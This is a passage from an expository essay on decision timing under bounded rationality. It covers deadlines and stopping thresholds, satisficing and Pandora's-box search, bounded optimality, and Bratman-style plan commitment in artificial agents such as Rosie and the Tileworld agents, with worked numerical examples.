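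The best time to decide does not depend on the stakes. Delay here removes a share of whatever is at stake, so doubling the option's value doubles $V(t)$ at every $t$ and leaves the maximum at the same $t$. In Horvitz and Breese's model of thinking, each second subtracts a fixed amount instead, so an agent with more at stake should think for longer.

If she got a warning at the last moment, she could keep thinking until then and act on her best answer so far. Her expected result would be $1/(1+k)$, which is 0.67 at $k=0.5$, compared with 0.38 without a warning. An anytime algorithm is especially useful here because it has an answer ready when the warning comes.

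The same formula can also apply when an option stays available but the agent's information goes out of date. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that reads its sensors once and then reasons from those readings while the world keeps changing. If $k$ measures how fast the readings lose their value, the robot should stop reasoning at the same $t^*$.

How quickly an option disappears may also depend on how good it is. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies an observer who must judge from a noisy signal whether a reward is favourable, and claim it before a random deadline that depends on its value. The fact that an offer is still open is then evidence of how good it is. Suppose half of all new flat listings are good, and each good flat leaves the market at a constant rate of 1 a day and each bad one at 0.2. If a buyer knows nothing else about a flat, the chance that it is good falls to 17% if it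 is still available after two days.

To choose the best moment to answer, an agent needs to know how fast her answers improve. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* describes an experiment much like the example above. The experimenters measured how each person's accuracy rose with time, then offered rewards that shrank as the person waited. These two curves let them calculate the response time with the highest expected gain. People's actual response times depended on whether they perceived their performance as improving.

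### Why the threshold falls

The agent with the expiring option can set her stopping time in advance, because her answer improves on a known schedule. But often an agent doesn't know how quickly the evidence will favor one answer. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* explains that many psychologists model such decisions as the accumulation of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The agent with the file followed such a rule when she read until one answer led by three pages.

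Now suppose someone may take the file away while she is reading a page, in which case she gets nothing, as if she had answered wrongly. The cost and reliability of each page stay the same. If the chance of losing the file is the same for every page, her best rule is as follows.

| Chance of losing the file during a page | Answer when one side leads by |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9% | 3 pages |
| 0.9% to 5.3% | 2 pages |
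| 5.3% to 25.7% | 1 page |
| Above 25.7% | No lead needed: guess at once |

A constant risk lowers her threshold but keeps it the same over time. Her threshold falls as she reads only if the risk rises. With most uncertain deadlines the risk does rise, because the longer she has gone without reaching the deadline, the more likely it is to come soon.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove this in general. An agent observes a series of signals and has to decide which of two hypotheses is true. She wants to minimise

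$$P(\text{wrong answer in time})+c\,E[\tau]+d\,P(\text{too late}),$$

where $\tau$ is the time until she answers or the deadline arrives, $c$ is the cost of each unit of delay, and $d$ is the cost of missing the deadline. Let $C_t$ be the set of probabilities at which she should continue at time $t$. They show that $C_{t+1}$ always lies inside $C_t$. If she holds the same belief at two different times, answering would be just as accurate at either, but waiting is more dangerous at the later one. So if it is worth continuing at the later time, it was also worth continuing at the earlier one. If the deadline is certain to come eventually, the two thresholds finally meet and she should answer whatever she believes.

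A known deadline also lowers the threshold. If the agent with the file can read only two more pages, she should decide now if one answer is ahead by two, because the remaining pages could at most produce a tie. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, greater uncertainty about the deadline made the threshold fall earlier, since the agent had to allow for an early one.

The proof requires that the deadline not become less imminent as time passes, and that missing it be at least as bad as guessing. The first condition fails if, for example, a shop closes at either five or nine o'clock and a customer doesn't know which. If she is still inside at ten past five, she knows she has until nine, so she can go back to demanding strong evidence before she chooses.

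Frazier and Yu predict that people who are unsure how much time has passed should respond earlier and make more mistakes. Miletić and van Maanen report in *Caution in decision-making under time pressure is mediated by timing ability* that people's caution under time pressure depends on how well they judge time.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, find that even without a deadline, the evidence threshold for deciding should eventually fall if the agent doesn't know how much her options differ in value. A long deliberation without a clear result suggests that the options are nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

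Suppose a buyer is comparing two flats. Her belief about the difference in their value to her has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Each visit gives her a reading of that difference, with an error whose standard deviation is also 10. As long as the flats still look equal, learning the true difference would be worth about 0.4 times the standard deviation of her current belief. That is 4 before any visits, 2 after three visits and 0.8 after 24. If each visit costs 1, she should have chosen by then, at random if necessary. By contrast, the agent with the file knows that one answer is right and how informative each page is. A tie after 24 pages leaves her as uncertain as when she started, so she should keep reading if nobody will take the file away.

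Fudenberg and colleagues prove that in their model the threshold eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, though it doesn't have to fall at every moment. They also show how the threshold affects accuracy. If evidence favours the better option at an average rate $\delta$, with noise measured by $\alpha$, the odds that a choice made at time $t$ is correct are

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\, b(t)}{\alpha^2}\right),$$

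where $b(t)$ is the threshold at that time. With a constant threshold, quick and slow choices are equally accurate. With a falling one, slow choices are less accurate, which is what many experiments find. Taking more time doesn't cause these errors. The slow choices are mostly the ones where the evidence was weak. Comparing one person with another can give the opposite pattern, because someone for whom time is very costly will use a lower threshold throughout, and so be both fast and often wrong.

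### Too long on close choices

People take longer to choose between options of similar value. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) gave people 27 choices between payments at different dates. They tested a model in which people's estimates of value improve with time and people allocate their time optimally, so they spend less of it when one option is much better. The model explained 54% of the variation in average decision time.

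That result supports the predicted pattern, but experiments published in 2016 indicate that people still spend too long choosing between nearly equal options. In these experiments, as in many everyday choices, the hardest decisions were the ones where choosing correctly gained the least. People had incentives to spend their time where a correct choice was worth more, but didn't respond to them. They used their time better when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long.

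A time limit only removes options, so it can't help someone who already stops at the right point. The improvement is therefore better evidence of overthinking than long decision times are. But a limit could interrupt someone who is making progress on a complicated and important choice. According to *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024), response time alone isn't always a reliable measure of a problem's complexity. A fixed cut-off seems best suited to familiar, repeated choices, where a long delay usually means the options are close.

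Time limits can also change how people choose. In an experiment with 99 online participants, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found that people in a hurry repeated their past choices more often and paid less attention to expected rewards and uncertainty. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure reduced present bias, a form of short-sightedness, apparently because people attended more to the size of the payoffs than to their timing. The review calls for more work before drawing firm conclusions.

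### Responses worked out beforehand

If people fall back on familiar responses under pressure, they can benefit from preparing good ones in advance. The expiring option at $k=2$ could represent a way out of a burning building. Someone who starts thinking when the alarm sounds can expect a value of 0.15. If she has already spent 3 units of time on the problem, she can act at once with an answer of quality 0.95.

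Suppose each unit of thinking on a quiet evening lowers her result by 0.01. Preparing then lowers it by 0.03 in total but improves it by 0.80 if there is a fire, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a fire is above about 4%. If the exit stayed open for as long as she liked, she would have no reason to prepare, because she could do the same thinking after the alarm, with the same loss of 0.03, and only if there was a fire.

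The prepared answer helps only if she doesn't use up the time by thinking again. Suppose its quality is $q$, and that further thought would close the remaining gap at the usual rate. She should act at once if

$$q\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

At $k=2$, this is true of any answer with a quality of at least one third. More thought would improve such an answer, but not enough to outweigh the risk of losing the option. Checking whether the condition holds would also take time, so she does better to decide in advance to follow the response. This plan needs no lock or fine, because she has no contrary preference to overcome.

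The prepared response may not suit the emergency that occurs. Suppose it is useless when it doesn't fit, and she can't tell whether it fits without stopping to think. She should still follow it if the chance that it fits is above 16% at $k=2$, 41% at $k=0.5$, or 75% at $k=0.1$. In a fast emergency, a crude drill can therefore be better than stopping to think, even if the drill is often wrong.

Russell and Subramanian extend this idea to everything an agent does. A machine $M$ can run only certain programs, which make up the set $\mathcal L_M$. If $V(l,M,\mathbf E)$ is the expected result of running program $l$ on that machine in a range of environments $\mathbf E$, a *bounded-optimal* agent runs

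$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\,\in\,\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E).$$

Some program always meets the standard of bounded optimality, which isn't true of perfect rationality. For a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, at least one program that fits will have the best expected score under tournament rules. A program that found perfect moves but ran out of time would score badly. The machine doesn't have to work out during play whether its program is the best one, so it avoids the regress of thinking about how long to think. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the shift in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules.

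The designer still has to find the program, which may be far harder than playing a game of chess. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best program for their eight-megabyte computer. They can do so for a simpler agent that chooses from a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is known, the agent should run the single best procedure that will finish in time. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should run the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting that loss.

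When a deadline is uncertain, it can be worth running several procedures in order, from lowest quality to highest. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and has a quality of 0.4, a slow one takes 6 seconds and has a quality of 0.9, and the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When a signal announces the deadline, the agent acts on the best answer it has.

| Program | Expected quality |
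|---|---|
| Quick procedure only | 0.36 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.36 |
| Quick procedure, then slow | 0.51 |

The two procedures together work like a simple anytime algorithm. Russell and Subramanian tested sequences of procedures like this in a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. Its instant default was to send the letter to a reject bin. At the best average speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. When arrival times varied more, the single network did worse, but the sequence was largely unaffected. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a bounded agent should have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication".

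These results assume that the designer knows how good each procedure is. Russell and Subramanian show that if an agent learns procedures that are within $\epsilon$ of the best for their running time, and misjudges their quality by at most $\epsilon_q$, its program loses at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$ compared with the ideal one. But the result doesn't cover an agent that prepared for one environment and finds itself in another.

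### Setting out before the plan is complete

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) point out in *Stop! Planner Time* that an agent that could plan all its tasks in advance would never have to choose between thinking and acting. Robots usually can't foresee every task. An autonomous vehicle, for example, may have to divide one battery's charge between computing a better route and driving.

Budd and colleagues study a robot that repeatedly decides whether to continue planning or carry out its best plan so far. They note that real planners rarely improve their answers smoothly, although the worked example above assumed smooth improvement. A route planner may make little progress for some time and then improve suddenly when it finds a way round the other side of an obstacle. Many planners also can't compute exactly how good their current plan is. Budd and colleagues therefore train a neural network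 on many practice problems to decide when to stop planning, based on the planner's progress and the problem's difficulty. The rule for when to stop is thus itself prepared in advance, and applying it takes very little time. Budd and colleagues demonstrate the method in two settings, including a simulated race track where the car sometimes fails to accelerate.

Their robot can set out with an incomplete plan. It follows the plan as far as it goes and uses a simple default in any situation the plan doesn't cover, but it does no more planning once it sets out. Dean and Boddy's earlier design runs planning and acting at the same time on separate processors, so the robot can keep planning for later events while it responds to the current one.

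An agent who can think on the way may do well to commit to a first step before she knows the rest of the plan. Suppose a traveller could work out the best route across a city in twenty minutes, but a tram to the central station leaves now. Based on her planning so far, there is an 80% chance that the best route starts with this tram. If she waits to finish planning, she will miss the tram and lose 15. If she boards and the tram turns out to be the wrong one, she will lose 30 by going back. Boarding now has an expected loss of 0.2 · 30 = 6, compared with 15 for waiting, so she should board and plan the rest on the way.

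In general, if $p$ is the chance that the first step is right, $r$ the cost of reversing it and $w$ the cost of waiting until the plan is complete, she should take the step early when

$$(1-p)\,r<w.$$

If the tram were a non-stop train and having to come back meant a loss of 100, the expected loss would be 20, and she should finish planning first. The authority deciding about the dam had the same reason to wait, but it was waiting for new facts, while the traveller only needs to finish thinking. Boarding the tram also leaves her less to plan, because she can ignore every route that doesn't go through the central station.

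## Satisficing: stopping at an option that is good enough

The traveller knew enough to weigh missing the tram against the risk of boarding the wrong one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon asked how people choose when they lack the information for such a comparison. He thought that people have far less knowledge and computing power than standard theory assumed. On his account, they consider options one at a time and take the first that meets a standard they have set, the *aspiration level*. Economists and philosophers now call this *satisficing*.

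One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He must accept or refuse each offer before he receives the next, and he takes the first that is high enough. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon argues that he may never face that choice, because the two offers don't arrive together.

The seller's aspiration level changes with experience. It rises if he easily finds satisfactory offers, but if he has trouble finding any, it falls until an offer meets it. He can also respond to failure by looking for more buyers. Simon suggests that more persistent people widen their search more and lower their standards less.

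Satisficing can greatly reduce computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. In two such positions, he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

### When the first good offer is the best choice

Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a seller pays 0.02 for each one she gets. If she already has an offer of $z$, another will improve on it by an average of

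$$\int_z^1 (x-z)\,dx=\frac{(1-z)^2}{2}.$$

The expected gain from seeing another offer exceeds the 0.02 cost as long as the current offer, $z$, is below 0.8, so she should accept anything above 0.8 and otherwise continue. One offer in five is high enough. On average, she pays 0.10 to see five offers and accepts one worth 0.9, which leaves her with 0.8.

| Accepts anything above | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Result after costs |
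|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A seller who picks a level between 0.6 and 0.9 without doing this calculation loses at most 0.05. Setting the level much too high is worse than setting it too low. A seller who takes the first offer still ends up with 0.48, while one who holds out for 0.98 spends more on the search than she gets from the sale.

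The best acceptance level can also fall during a search. Simon calculates the lowest price a seller should accept each day when she has to sell by a deadline. Each day's price equals what she can expect to get if she refuses that day's offer and sets her later prices optimally, so she can find the prices by backward induction. If she has five days to sell and gets one offer a day at no cost, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her lowest prices for the first four days are 0.74, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50, and on the last day she accepts any offer.

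She should also lower the minimum price she will accept if she learns that the market is worse than she thought. If offers never exceed 0.5 and each costs 0.02 to obtain, the best minimum is about 0.36, and a seller who insisted on 0.8 would search forever. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that for many ways of learning during a search, the best rule is still to stop at a *reservation price*, a cut-off like the seller's 0.8.

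Flats, jobs and research projects often differ in known ways before anyone examines them, so a searcher also has to decide where to look first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solves this problem for a searcher called Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes. Opening box $i$ costs her $c_i$ and reveals a reward $x_i$, which is independent of the other rewards. She may open the boxes in any order but can keep only one reward. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price $z_i$ satisfies

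$$c_i=E\big[\max(x_i-z_i,\,0)\big],$$

the same condition that gave the seller 0.8. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

The best order for exploring options can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, simplified here by leaving out delays and interest, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save the company 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, better on average and less risky. But the company should start with omega, because its reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70.

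If the company starts with alpha, it will go on to develop omega whatever happens, since even a saving of 100 is below 140. It therefore always pays for both, and its expected net gain is 75. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha one time in five, saving 15 each time, which raises the expected gain to 78. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation, that opening the better-looking box first doesn't help Pandora decide what to do next. With delays and interest included, starting with omega is still better, but only by 56.3 to 55.9.

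Only rewards above $z_i$ affect a box's reservation price. Pandora should therefore open boxes with a small chance of a large reward early, because she can stop searching if one succeeds and loses only the cost of opening it if it fails. She opens the boxes with the highest reservation prices first, so the minimum reward she will accept falls as she goes on.

Weitzman warns that his rule "does not readily generalize". It doesn't cover cases where opening one box tells the searcher something about another, or where she can't return to an option she passed over. It also assumes that she must open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that if she may take a box unopened, both the best order and the best stopping rule can change. For example, someone who has one flat left to see and would take it whatever she found can skip the visit.

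### Whether satisficing is maximising in disguise

The seller who accepts anything above 0.8 behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8, so satisficing can look like just maximising with search costs included.

Simon argues that satisficing and optimizing require different knowledge. Once a seller has an acceptance price, she only needs to compare each offer with it. To calculate the best acceptance price, she also needs "virtually complete information" about how likely every later offer is. If she lacks this information, she will probably start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers until she accepts one, without calculating any probabilities. Simon grants that if she could measure payoffs and search costs on the same scale, she could ask how persistent she ought to be, but he argues that people generally can't make that measurement.

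Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that maximising and satisficing differ even when they lead to the same option. A maximiser stops because she judges that searching further isn't worthwhile, while a satisficer stops because what she has is good enough. Schmidtz also notes that working out exactly when to stop searching for toothpaste could take more effort than any toothpaste is worth, which is an example of the regress of deciding how long to think.

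Maximisers and satisficers can also respond differently when costs change. If the cost of an offer doubles to 0.04, the best acceptance level falls to 0.72. A seller who maximises will lower her price at once, but a satisficer will do so only when she notices that the search is going badly.

The case for treating satisficing as maximising is stronger when we ask why satisficing is a good rule. We judged each aspiration level in the table above by its average result after costs, and Simon accepts that comparing two procedures usually requires some broader standard of this kind. Maximising can therefore explain why an aspiration level works well for the seller, even if she has never tried to maximise anything.

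### Plans that have no best version

Simon's seller could have calculated the best price if she had known more about future offers. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that there is usually no best plan, however much the agent knows. He was trying to design machines that could act on their own in complex surroundings, such as a rover on an unexplored planet.

One of his examples is an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose, with numbers added, that delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, delivering it to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but adding another errand to the office 2 plan could make that plan worth more again. As long as there is something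 else worth doing, every plan is worth less than some other plan, so a robot that could adopt only an unbeaten plan could never adopt one.

The robot could avoid this by comparing plans for its whole future, since nobody can add an errand to a plan that already covers everything. Pollock replies that no real agent could construct such a plan. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to prepare for $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe ($10^{78}$, by an estimate he cites).

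People often find good plans without considering all these situations. In another of Pollock's examples, a player earns 100 dollars for each of 300 blocks that a robot arm removes from a table. Each block has a button that makes the arm try to remove it, and each press costs 2 dollars. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes those only one time in ten. It always removes the others. The player gets 300 presses, and can pay a dollar between presses to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to press each button once and never look. A first press has an expected gain of 53 dollars. A second press on a block that is still there has an expected gain of only 8, because that block must be greasy.

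Pollock proposes that an agent should combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, and adopt a new plan if doing so raises the expected value of the whole. In *Thinking about Acting*, he develops this into a general theory for agents with limited memory and computing power, which look for good master plans and improve them as they find better ones. Unlike Simon's seller, such an agent has no fixed level at which it stops looking for improvements.

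The argument does not show that the robot should ever choose the worse of two plans it has compared. If both deliveries have to fit into the same master plan, and office 1 adds 10 to that plan's value while office 2 adds 8, the robot should go to office 1. It can always pick the best plan it has thought of, but it can't know whether there is a better one, so it still has to decide how long to keep looking.

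### Turning down something better

Michael Slote, another philosopher, defends the bolder claim that it can be rational to turn down an option one knows to be better because another is good enough. In one of his examples, a man who has had a good lunch refuses an afternoon snack. He would enjoy it and it would do him no harm, but he feels fine as he is. Slote also argues, in a passage that Schmidtz quotes, that someone who always wants the most "will take pains and suffer anxieties that a more casual individual will avoid".

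Schmidtz agrees about the anxieties but thinks they are instead a reason not to insist on the best house or wardrobe, because the effort could make one's life as a whole go worse. Someone who wants her whole life to go as well as possible will therefore satisfice in much of it. Michael Byron similarly argues that settling for less is rational as a way of doing better overall. Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which is a matter of how much someone wants. On this distinction, the man who refuses the snack may not want any more, in which case he isn't giving up anything he values.

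Suppose an agent can see every option without spending time or effort and has already ranked them all, like the benchmark agent in the first section. Satisficing saves her no searching or comparing. If she takes an option worth 7 when one worth 10 is available, she loses 3 and gains nothing. Any anxiety about choosing the better option, or pride in restraint, should already have counted in the ranking. She therefore has no instrumental reason to settle for less, meaning no reason based on how well the choice serves her goals. Slote could still say that rationality is not only a matter of getting what one wants, and this example does not refute him.

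This conclusion holds only if she has finished ranking the options and one of them is best. It therefore doesn't cover the chess player, who sees every legal move but hasn't ranked them, or Eve, who had no best number of pieces to take.

### How people stop searching

Final choices alone can't show whether people satisfice. If someone chooses a poor option, it may have been the first satisfactory one she saw, or she may never have seen the others. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) therefore proposed recording how a person's provisional choice changes while she is still thinking.

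Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, used this method with students in New York. The options were amounts of money written out as sums in words, so students had to do arithmetic to learn what each was worth. Each set contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. Most amounts were small. The average was about 4 dollars, and none was above 35. The students saw a graph of this distribution beforehand.

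In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of what they could have won. In the second, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option.

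| Options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best, free choice | Missed the best, random moment | Estimated stopping level, random moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

Two findings support Simon. When students changed their selection, they nearly always switched to a larger amount, as they would if they worked out one sum at a time and kept the best so far. They also tended to continue if their current amount was below a certain level and stop if it was above. With one level for each kind of set, this rule matched about 86% of decisions about simple sums and 78% about complicated ones, compared with 50% if students had stopped at random. These estimates exclude 8 of the 76 students, whose selections didn't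 clearly fit a one-by-one search.

Caplin and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that students searched for a fixed time, but those who found a large amount early stopped sooner than the rest. The second was that students looked at every option but made mistakes in arithmetic. These mistakes would have had to be very large to explain the students' choices, and the students would have switched to smaller amounts more often than they did. Even with such large errors, simulated choices missed the best of 40 complicated options only 44% of the time, compared with 81% for the students.

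The students' levels were not the ones a maximiser would choose. It makes sense that they accepted less when the sums were complicated, because those take more effort. But their levels also rose with the number of options, which does not affect the best level. In the free-choice experiment, they stopped at about $10.05 with 10 simple options and $16.38 with 40. Given the distribution of amounts, the first level is best for someone who would pay about 32 cents to avoid checking another sum, and the second for someone who would pay about 6 cents, even though the sums were equally hard in both cases.

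Because the payment moment was random, a better option was less likely to count the later a student found it, so a maximiser would have lowered her level during the round. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that students did this. They suggest that students may have been using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through a large selection also teaches people what is available.

The same data show that when someone else arranges the options, a satisficer risks missing the best one. About half the students in the second experiment searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option if it was near the bottom.

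Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. They found that people were good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at, and that their rule for when to stop combined features of satisficing and optimal search. People's standards thus seem to respond to their circumstances, but less precisely than optimal search requires.

### Sticking to the level

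An aspiration level is a commitment about when to stop searching, but it is only a plan, since the searcher can still refuse a satisfactory option without penalty. Schmidtz describes it as a constraint that people impose on one pursuit for the sake of their wider goals. He reports that Jay Rosenberg, before looking for a house, listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85% of them. He bought it and was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

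A seller who knows the market, thinks without effort and has no present bias would lose nothing by reconsidering her level at every offer, because she would choose 0.8 each time. But if each reconsideration cost her as much as getting an offer, her average result would fall from 0.80 to 0.70.

A seller with present bias can lose more. Suppose she gets her money as soon as she accepts, and gives half weight to everything later. Before the search begins, she wants to hold out for 0.8. But once she has an offer, continuing means paying 0.02 now for a later result worth 0.82 on average, which she values at 0.41 today. So she accepts anything above 0.39, although she expects to hold out for 0.8 next time. If she can change her minimum at every offer, her average result is 0.66. If she foresees that she will keep giving in, she expects less from continuing, so she accepts anything above 0.30 and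 averages 0.62.

Raising the level can be just as harmful. Suppose a seller gets an offer of 0.85 and decides to hold out for more than 0.9. If the offer lapses, she has given up 0.85 for an average result of 0.75. If she raises her level every time an offer meets it, she will never sell.

Schmidtz thinks an aspiration level can be revised. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes in an unfamiliar neighbourhood may conclude that she was too pessimistic, and look for something better. That is reasonable if the first house is evidence about the others. The seller with an offer of 0.85 doesn't have this reason to raise her aspiration level, because she knew from the start that one offer in five would be above 0.8.

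## Plans as commitments that save thinking

The seller who keeps to her aspiration level doesn't have to work it out again at every offer. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that plans of all kinds save thought in this way, and that people who need time to think need plans they don't readily reopen.

He starts by asking why we make plans at all instead of deciding what to do as each situation arises. One answer is that we often have little time to think when we have to act, so it helps to have done the thinking earlier, as with a prepared response to a fire. The other is that plans help us coordinate. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange her weekend around the flight, and her husband can arrange to meet her.

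Plans usually leave the details open. The traveller still has to decide how to get to the airport, but her other plans narrow the choice. If she is meeting an old friend in the afternoon, she can't take the afternoon limousine, so she only has to compare a taxi and a bus. She never has to work out the best of everything she could do on Sunday.

This can save a lot of work. Suppose she has three things to settle, with ten options for each. There are $10^3=1{,}000$ combinations to compare. If she settles one thing at a time and fits each choice to the earlier ones, she considers at most 30 options. However, an early choice may rule out the best combination.

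She saves this work only if she leaves the earlier choices alone. If she reopened the first question whenever she reached the next, she would soon be comparing combinations again. Bratman therefore thinks that by default she should not reconsider, sometimes even after she learns something new. Suppose she has decided to go to the theatre and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either discovery might change her mind if she thought about it, but in Bratman's view she may reasonably go in without doing so. If she learned that the performance was cancelled, she would have to think again, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes is impossible.

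### A filter and an override

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. The agent finds new options by working out how to carry out its plans and by noticing changes around it. A *compatibility filter* checks each option against the agent's existing plans. The agent then deliberates about the options that fit and normally ignores the rest.

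The check has to be quick, so it may test only something simple, such as whether two activities overlap in time. It will then sometimes pass an option that conflicts with a plan or block one that doesn't. Leaving plans incomplete makes conflicts rarer. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but she can plan to buy the book if she leaves open how she'll pay, since she could use a card.

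An agent that ignored every option that conflicted with its plans would miss emergencies and bargains. The design therefore includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent considers such an option anyway. The agent then compares the option with the plan and may still keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new one. They describe six things that could happen when she arrives, shown here with numbers added.

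| What Rosie finds | Gain from switching | Cost of thinking | What she does | Effect of her response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turned the contrast down | 50 | 2 | Thinks, then turns it up | Gains 48 |
| She could repair the old tube, which is slightly better | 1 | 2 | Thinks, then repairs it | Loses 1 |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | 0 | 2 | Thinks, then replaces it | Loses 2 |
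| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | 0 | 2 | Replaces it as planned | Saves 2 |
| There is a slightly better spare, on a busy day | 1 | 2 | Replaces it as planned | Saves 1 |
| There is a slightly better spare, on a quiet day | 1 | 0.2 | Replaces it as planned | Misses 0.8 |

On the busy day, Rosie installs a tube that she would have rejected if she had thought about it. She is right not to, because the time she would need to find a better option is worth more than the improvement.

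Ideally, the override would make the agent deliberate only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can guarantee this. If an override were always triggered in exactly those cases, the agent could switch whenever it was triggered and would have no use for deliberation. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* adds that the override must also use fewer resources than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. A check that uses far fewer resources than deliberation will sometimes give a different answer.

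Suppose 5% of conflicting options are worth switching to, each for a gain of 20. Deliberating about an option costs 2, and the override check costs 0.05. If the check catches a share $h$ of the worthwhile options and is also triggered by a share $f$ of the others, the average result per option is

$$0.05\,h\,(20-2)-0.95\,f\cdot 2-0.05.$$

| Policy | Worthwhile options caught | False alarms | Average result per option |
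|---|---|---|---|
| Never reconsider, no check | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Strict override | 50% | 2% | 0.36 |
| Moderate override | 80% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Lax override | 98% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Deliberate about every option, no check | 100% | 100% | −1.00 |

The moderate override is best here, although it misses one worthwhile option in five. A more sensitive override would miss fewer, but the agent would waste more time on options that aren't worthwhile. The right sensitivity depends on the stakes. Bratman and colleagues suggest that if picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider her plan whenever she might avoid using one, and that if two kinds of tube are almost the same, she should not stop to compare them.

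Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, describes the effect of a plan in terms of standard decision theory. The agent first drops every option whose probability of achieving what she intends is below $p$. She then groups the remaining options by how they would achieve it. A traveller who must reach the airport might drop anything with less than a 90% chance of getting her there, and then choose between "taxi" and "bus" without comparing taxi companies. If $p$ is 0, she drops no options and chooses as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would. A higher $p$ leaves her less to think about but may exclude the option with the highest expected utility. Roy also finds that once the agent has dropped some options, her preferences among the rest generally violate an assumption that the standard theory needs to represent her as maximising expected utility.

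### Bold and cautious agents

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld to test such designs. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in which the agent only had to reach a hole to score. Their agents always knew where the current holes were, but not when those would vanish or where and when new ones would appear. A *bold* agent finished each plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent replanned at every step.

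Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes four. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units, while the cautious agent plans ten times and arrives after 50. If the hole has a 2% chance of vanishing in each unit of time, it is still there for the bold agent 75% of the time and for the cautious agent 36% of the time. But if the hole vanishes early in the journey, the bold agent walks the rest of the way for nothing, and it also walks past any closer hole that appears.

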